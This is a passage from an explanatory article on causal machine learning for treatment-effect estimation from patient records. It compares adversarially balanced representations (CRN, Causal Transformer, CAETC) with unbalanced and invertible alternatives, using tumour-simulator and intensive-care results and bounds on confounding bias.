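PriMeD was slightly more accurate and had smaller gaps, so it avoided the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A rival method had an equally small gap for insurance, although the researchers describe PriMeD as the fairest on every measure. For repeat knee operations, a prediction from U alone had about the same gap between races as the full model (0.0056 against 0.0055) but a lower AUROC (0.641 against 0.682).

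PriMeD takes its name from the deconfounder, a method by Wang and Blei that infers a hidden confounder from how several treatments occur together. PriMeD has no treatment variable, so it applies the idea to ordinary features. Although it can make predictions more even across groups, it cannot estimate a drug's effect on a patient.

*Causal machine learning for reliable real-world evidence generation in healthcare*, Zhang's 2023 doctoral dissertation, includes treatments. One part infers unrecorded confounders from the combinations of drugs that doctors prescribe together. Another uses the records of patients with coronary artery disease to estimate whether treatment decisions were fair in a causal sense, and finds disparities by gender and race. This measures the effect of the sensitive attribute A on the treatment T in real patients. Zhang also found that social factors of the kind hospital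 records usually omit made no significant difference to the estimated response to treatment once the analysis included patients' clinical features. This is encouraging for methods that rely on proxies, since it suggests that clinical records already reflect much of what matters about a patient's circumstances. However, the finding concerns treatment response, and does not establish that the records also contain a proxy for whatever made doctors treat men and women differently.

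## Hiding the treatment instead of the patient's group

The Fair Causal VAE trains its encoder to keep information that predicts which treatment a patient received, while another family of methods trains the encoder to remove it. These methods use the same adversarial training as LAFTR, except that the adversary predicts the treatment T instead of the group A. They aim to estimate what a treatment would do for a patient, and they treat A as an ordinary feature in X.

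### Balanced representations

In the two-group hospital, 800 of the 1,000 treated patients belong to group 0, and 800 of the 1,000 untreated patients belong to group 1. A network trained on the treated patients to predict recovery with the drug therefore learns mostly from group 0. It then has to predict how the untreated patients, who are mostly from group 1, would have recovered with the drug. Nobody can check those counterfactual predictions against the records.

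Johansson, Shalit and Sontag recognised this as a form of dataset shift. In *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016), they proposed learning a balanced representation Z, whose distribution is similar among treated and untreated patients. If the distributions are similar, a rule that works for one group should also work for the other. They measured the distance between the two distributions and added it to the training objective as a penalty, without using an adversary.

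In *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016), the same three researchers proved a bound that justifies the penalty. It limits the error in the estimated effects for individual patients in terms of two quantities: the network's error on the recorded outcomes and the distance between treated and untreated patients in Z. An analyst can estimate both from the records but cannot observe the error in the effects. The bound assumes no hidden confounders, and the researchers left open how much weight the distance should get.

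If the records contain every confounder, the estimates are unbiased even without balancing, but they are less precise for kinds of patients who rarely appear in the data, as Seedat, Imrie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Continuous-Time Modeling of Counterfactual Outcomes Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*. In the two-group hospital, a network that received A and T would estimate the 10-point benefit correctly without balancing. Balancing is meant for harder cases, in which patients have hundreds of features and few treated patients resemble a given untreated one.

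### Confounding that changes over time

Many patients receive a series of treatments, and doctors choose each one after seeing how the patient responded to the last. In an example from *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (Bica, Jordon and colleagues, 2020), doctors prescribe a drug when a patient's white blood cell count, which an earlier drug affected, has been abnormal for some time. If patients with abnormal counts are more likely to die, the second drug will look harmful unless the analyst adjusts for the count.

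But the count is also a result of the first drug. Adjusting for it removes part of the first drug's effect, as in the earlier blood pressure example, but not adjusting for it leaves the second drug's effect confounded. So neither choice is right for estimating the effect of both drugs in sequence.

The standard solution in epidemiology is to apply inverse probability weighting at every step and multiply each patient's weights together. A patient whose treatment had a 20% probability at each of seven steps would have a weight of 5⁷, or 78,125, and a few such patients can dominate the estimate.

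### The Counterfactual Recurrent Network

Bica and colleagues avoid these weights by balancing the representation at every step. Their Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN) has an encoder for the past and a decoder for the future. The encoder works as follows:

1. At time t, it receives the patient's history H, which consists of all features recorded so far, all earlier treatments, and fixed characteristics such as sex.
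2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, turns the history into a representation Z.
3. A classifier, which is the adversary, uses Z to predict the treatment T that the patient receives at time t.
4. An outcome network uses Z and T to predict the next outcome Y.

Training uses two losses. The treatment loss is the cross-entropy

L_T = −log p(T | Z)

where p(T | Z) is the probability that the classifier gave to the treatment the patient actually received. The outcome loss is the squared error

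L_Y = (Y − Ŷ)²

where Ŷ is the predicted outcome. The encoder and the outcome network minimise

L = L_Y − λ·L_T

while the classifier minimises L_T. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the classifier fail. In practice, training does this by gradient reversal, the sign-flipping technique of Ganin and colleagues. With four equally common treatments, a classifier that can only guess has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, so that is the value the encoder pushes towards. Training starts with a small λ and increases it.

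The decoder starts from the encoder's last representation and receives a planned sequence of treatments. It predicts the outcome one step ahead, takes that prediction as its next input, and continues to the end of the plan. It also has an adversary that keeps its representation balanced at each step. A doctor could run several plans for the same patient and compare the predicted outcomes.

By Theorem 1 in the CRN paper, the adversarial game reaches its best solution if and only if Z is balanced, meaning that it has the same distribution in every treatment group. The theorem doesn't guarantee that predictions from Z are correct, because it doesn't involve Y. An encoder that gives every patient the same Z would satisfy it, and only the outcome loss penalizes that solution. Bica and colleagues list a guarantee on the error of the counterfactual predictions as future work.

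### The tumour-growth experiment

Real records contain no counterfactual outcomes to check predictions against, so Bica and colleagues used a simulator of lung tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Each day, a simulated patient could receive either treatment, both or neither. The probability of each treatment depended on the tumour's average diameter over the previous 15 days, and a parameter γ controlled how strongly. At γ = 0, every patient had a 50% chance of each treatment. At γ = 10, the chance was about 92% for a tumour 9.75 cm across and 8% for one of 3.25 cm.

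They trained the models on 10,000 patients and tested them on another 1,000, for whom they simulated the outcome of every treatment option. Without confounding, the neural networks all had errors close to 0.6% of the maximum tumour volume. At γ = 10, CRN's error one day ahead was 48.1% lower than that of the same network without the adversary (λ = 0). For γ above 6, it was about 17% lower than that of a recurrent network that used inverse probability weights.

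The researchers also tested how often each model chose the better of the two treatments and the best day to give it. The table shows the results for γ = 5.

| Measure | Days ahead | CRN | Recurrent network with weights | Linear model with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 3 | 2.43% | 3.16% | 6.75% |
| Prediction error | 7 | 3.93% | 6.21% | 8.52% |
| Right treatment | 3 | 83.1% | 75.3% | 73.9% |
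| Right treatment | 7 | 71.2% | 68.8% | 62.4% |
| Right day | 3 | 79.6% | 78.1% | 67.6% |
| Right day | 7 | 64.5% | 63.6% | 62.2% |

CRN did best on every measure, though its lead in choosing the day was small. This comparison left out the version without the adversary, so the rest of the design could explain CRN's results. The simulator also suited the method, because doctors' choices depended only on tumour size, which the models received as input. In 2022, Seedat and colleagues extended adversarial balancing to patients whose measurements come at irregular times, and their model had lower errors than CRN in simulations of such records.

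### Balancing only the confounders

CRN hides treatment from the whole representation. Chauhan, Molaei and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial De-confounding in Individualised Treatment Effects Estimation*, argue that this is too broad, because balancing features that are not confounders can add bias and variance. Their model handles a single treatment decision. It divides Z into five parts:

- one for confounders, which affect both treatment and outcome;
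- one for instruments, which affect only the treatment, such as a doctor's habits;
- three for features that affect only the outcome, either with the treatment, without it, or both.

A penalty discourages any feature from contributing to more than one part. The adversary is trained to predict the treatment from the confounder part alone, and gradient reversal trains that part to hide the treatment.

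On simulated data with 3,000 patients, adding the adversary to a network that already divided Z into five parts lowered the average error in the estimated effects from 0.412 to 0.401, each with a standard deviation of about 0.02. On the infant health data, it lowered the error from 1.403 to 1.384. But TARNet, a much simpler network with one shared representation, a separate outcome network for each treatment, and no adversary or balancing, had an error of only 1.094. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size and the partial overlap between treated and untreated patients. They also report that their model is sensitive to λ, the strength of the adversary.

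### What is lost when the treatment is hidden

A representation that reveals nothing about the treatment may no longer contain the confounder. In the two-group hospital, let Z be "high" for a share p of group 0 and a share q of group 1. Group 0 makes up 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones, so Z is "high" for

- 0.8p + 0.2q of the treated patients;
- 0.2p + 0.8q of the untreated patients.

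These two shares are equal only if p = q, which means that Z contains no information about the group. A perfectly balanced representation therefore has to drop A, and an analyst who uses it gets the confounded estimate of 28 points instead of 10, the same error that hiding the group causes.

If A affects only the outcome, treated and untreated patients have the same mix of groups, and the encoder can keep A. If A affects only the treatment, the encoder has to drop it, which does no harm because A is an instrument. If A affects both, the encoder has to drop a variable that the analyst needs for adjustment. Chauhan and colleagues' design applies the adversary to exactly the variables that affect both.

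The objection applies to any confounder. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors give them to patients whose blood pressure is falling, so blood pressure predicts the treatment. An adversary that hides the treatment also suppresses information about blood pressure in the representation, and the model can no longer identify who needs the drug.

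Imperfect training can reduce the problem. The outcome loss rewards the encoder for keeping A, since A predicts recovery, and the encoder can keep it when λ is small. The estimate then depends on how training balances predicting the outcome against hiding the treatment, and the training objective doesn't show how much of the confounder has been lost.

### Invertible representations

The loss cannot happen if the representation is invertible, meaning the original features can be recovered from it exactly. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) note in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* that the theory of balanced representations assumes invertibility, but that researchers seldom enforce it. Their overview covers 19 methods, including CRN, and only two of the 19 encourage it.

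They distinguish two kinds of damage from a representation that is not invertible:

- With a loss of heterogeneity, the estimate is correct as an average for all patients with the same Z, but it hides differences between them, as the two-stage method of Coston and colleagues can when the groups respond differently to a drug.
- With representation-induced confounding bias, the estimate is wrong even as an average, because Z has lost information about a confounder. The 28-point estimate is an example.

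A representation can safely discard instruments and irrelevant noise, but not confounders. But smaller representations reduce variance when there are few patients, so Melnychuk and colleagues accept that some information will be lost and estimate how much bias could result.

### Bounds on the bias

Their method compares how well the features X and the representation Z predict the treatment. The odds of treatment are the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it. For each value of Z, the method finds a number Γ that satisfies

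1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given X) / (odds of treatment given Z) ≤ Γ

for every patient with that value. If Γ = 1, Z has kept everything in X that predicts treatment, so it has introduced no confounding. A large Γ means that patients who look the same in Z had very different chances of treatment. Researchers who worry about hidden confounders usually have to guess a number like this from medical knowledge. Here an analyst can estimate it, because the lost information is still available in X.

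In the two-group hospital, suppose Z is the same for everybody. Half of the patients received the drug, so the odds of treatment given Z are 1. The odds are 4 in group 0, where 80% were treated, and 1/4 in group 1, where 20% were treated. Both differ from 1 by a factor of 4, so Γ = 4.

The bounds come from the worst and best cases. In the earlier reweighting, each of 200 treated patients counted five times and each of the other 800 treated patients counted 1.25 times. Someone who has only Z doesn't know which patients belong to the 200. If the 200 include all 160 treated patients who did not recover, the reweighted recovery rate with the drug is 60%. If all 200 recovered, it is 90%. The same reasoning gives a range of 35% to 72.5% without the drug. The drug's benefit therefore lies between 60 − 72.5 = −12.5 points and 90 − 35 = 55 points. This range includes the true benefit of 10 points,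 but it also includes negative values, so the data in Z cannot establish whether the drug helps or harms.

An analyst who can see A would adjust for it directly. The bounds are intended for records with many features, where direct adjustment is impractical. They are also conservative, because Γ increases when Z omits an instrument, even though omitting one causes no bias.

Melnychuk and colleagues tested whether the bounds lead to better decisions. A model recommends treatment if the whole range is above zero, no treatment if the whole range is below zero, and otherwise defers to a person. The table shows how often recommendations were wrong on simulated data with two features, after training on 1,000 patients. The deferral columns count only the cases where the model made a recommendation.

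| Method | Z has one number | With deferral | Z has two numbers | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing (TARNet) | 30.8% | 17.9% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Distance penalty (Wasserstein) | 35.0% | 20.7% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Stronger penalty (mean discrepancy) | 35.8% | 24.4% | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| No balancing, encouraged to be invertible | 29.5% | 28.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

When Z was a single number, it could not hold both features, and every method made many errors. With two numbers, the nearly invertible network did best before deferral, and the bounds made almost no difference, as expected when little information is lost. Elsewhere, some of the improvement comes from deferring the hard cases to someone else. The bounds also failed sometimes, as on the infant health data, where they raised the error rate of one strongly balanced model from 2.4% to 8.7%.

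The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether balancing itself helps. On the infant health data, with a five-number representation, a distance penalty lowered the error rate from 3.2% to 1.9%. On images of handwritten digits with simulated treatments, the strongest penalty raised the error rate from about 11% to 32%. All of these methods measured the distance directly, so the experiments did not test balancing with an adversary.

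### Tests with and without the adversary

Huang, Meng and colleagues tested the effect of the adversary in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* (2024). They compared CRN and the Causal Transformer, a 2022 successor with a different type of network, with the same models trained without balancing. The data came from the tumour simulator and from real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes. The table gives the error for predictions five steps ahead, averaged over five runs.

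| Test | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, unbalanced | CRN, balanced | CRN, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, γ = 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Tumours, γ = 3 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.69 | 0.96 |
| Tumours, γ = 10 | 7.49 | 5.08 | 7.33 | 7.73 |
| Tumours, trained at γ = 10 and tested at γ = 1 | 3.60 | 1.26 | 2.13 | 1.63 |
| Intensive care | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Balancing lowered the error in only one of the ten comparisons, by 0.4, which was much smaller than the variation between runs. The fourth row is the most relevant to confounding because the models were trained on strongly biased treatment decisions and then tested on patients whose treatment was close to random. Balancing should help most in this situation, but it nearly tripled the Transformer's average error, with results that varied widely between runs.

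These results conflict with the 48.1% improvement that Bica and colleagues reported. Huang and colleagues used the same simulator, also at γ = 10, and CRN's one-step-ahead error was 4.96 with the adversary and 4.71 without it. The two papers may disagree because one team tuned the version without the adversary better than the other did. Huang and colleagues were not promoting a rival method, which makes their comparison more credible than most in this field.

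They also looked for the cause. They trained a decoder to reconstruct patients' features from the Transformer's representation. At γ = 10, the decoder's error kept falling for the unbalanced representation but did not converge for the balanced one, which suggests that the adversary had removed much of the information in the features. In plots of Z, the balanced representation did not mix the treatment groups noticeably better than the unbalanced one. In another simulation, the differences between treatment groups faded after several time steps, leaving little for balancing to correct.

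The distance penalty did better in the same study. In simpler networks that do not model the sequence of events, it lowered the error on the tumour data at γ = 10 from 2.84 to 2.42. Huang and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly the features predict the treatment before deciding whether to balance, and looking for more stable methods.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the adversary with a gentler method that, at each training step, draws small random samples of patients from each treatment group and reduces the distance between the samples. On the tumour data at γ = 10, the average error was 4.15 with an adversary, 3.26 with no balancing and 3.23 with sampled matching. Sampled matching avoided the increase in error that the adversary caused, but was hardly more accurate than no balancing.

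On intensive-care records, they measured how much of each clinical variable a decoder could still recover. Compared with an unbalanced encoder, the adversary reduced the share of variance recovered by 9 percentage points for blood oxygen and 11 for glucose. Sampled matching reduced it by 4 points for blood oxygen and 1 for glucose. When they trained on patients of European descent and tested on patients of African descent, the prediction error six steps ahead was 6.55 with the adversary and 6.00 with sampled matching. They did not report results for an unbalanced model in that test, so we can't tell whether either kind of balancing improved predictions for these patients.

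### Adding reconstruction to the adversary

Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney (2026), in *CAETC*, keep the adversary but try to protect the features from it. Their encoder has to do three things at once:

- It keeps enough information to reconstruct the patient's current features, outcome and treatment.
- It hides the next treatment. The encoder tries to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, so that it gives every treatment the same probability.
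- It supports predictions of the next outcome. For each possible treatment, the model rescales and shifts the numbers in Z before making the prediction.

The table compares two versions of CAETC with earlier models on intensive-care data. The researchers could test counterfactual predictions up to ten steps ahead on the simulated outcomes. On the real outcomes, they could test only predictions for the treatments that patients received.

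| Model | Simulated outcomes | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without balancing | 0.554 | 7.51 |
| Recurrent network with weights | 0.654 | 8.01 |
| CRN | 0.578 | 7.54 |
| Causal Transformer | 0.684 | 7.56 |
| CAETC, recurrent network | 0.535 | 7.45 |
| CAETC, convolutional network | 0.547 | 7.41 |

CAETC had the lowest errors, but they were only about 3% lower than the plain recurrent network's on simulated outcomes and 1% lower on real ones. CRN and the Causal Transformer did worse than the plain network on both, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings.

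Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of CAETC to measure their effect. They trained it on tumour data with strong confounding (γ = 8) and tested it on data without any. The average error was 8.71 for the full model, 8.89 without the extra training signal for treatments that the patient did not receive, and 9.43 without the adversary as well. This is the best recent evidence for keeping an adversary, since the adversary reduced the error by about 6% in a model that also had to reconstruct the features. However, the results at each horizon had standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.6, so the gain is uncertain.

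The theory behind CAETC also has a gap. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the sum of the errors on recorded and counterfactual outcomes is at most

(error among treated patients) + (error among untreated patients) + W·√D

where both errors are on recorded outcomes, W is a constant that depends on the largest possible loss, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different Z is between treated and untreated patients. The proof assumes that Z is invertible. But an invertible encoder only relabels patients, and relabelling does not change this divergence. In the two-group hospital, an encoder that renamed the groups "red" and "blue" would still leave 80% of the treated patients red and 80% of the untreated ones blue. Under the theorem's own assumption, then, the adversary cannot reduce D at all.

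The real encoder can reduce D only because it is not fully invertible. It has to reconstruct the latest time step but can discard older parts of the history, including any confounders in them. Reconstructing the latest step also makes the next treatment harder to hide, because that step includes the current treatment, and a patient on a ventilator now will probably still be on one an hour later.

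Another approach keeps the information about treatment. Researchers have long adjusted for confounding with a single number, the propensity score, which is a patient's probability of receiving the treatment given their features. Melnychuk and colleagues note that this score can hide differences in treatment effects between patients but causes no confounding bias. In the two-group hospital, the score is 80% for group 0 and 20% for group 1, so comparing patients with equal scores means comparing them within groups, which gives the correct 10 points. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (2026) generalises such scores to a wider class of representations that lose no information about confounders. It criticises earlier work for usually either not checking for such losses or assuming that there are none.
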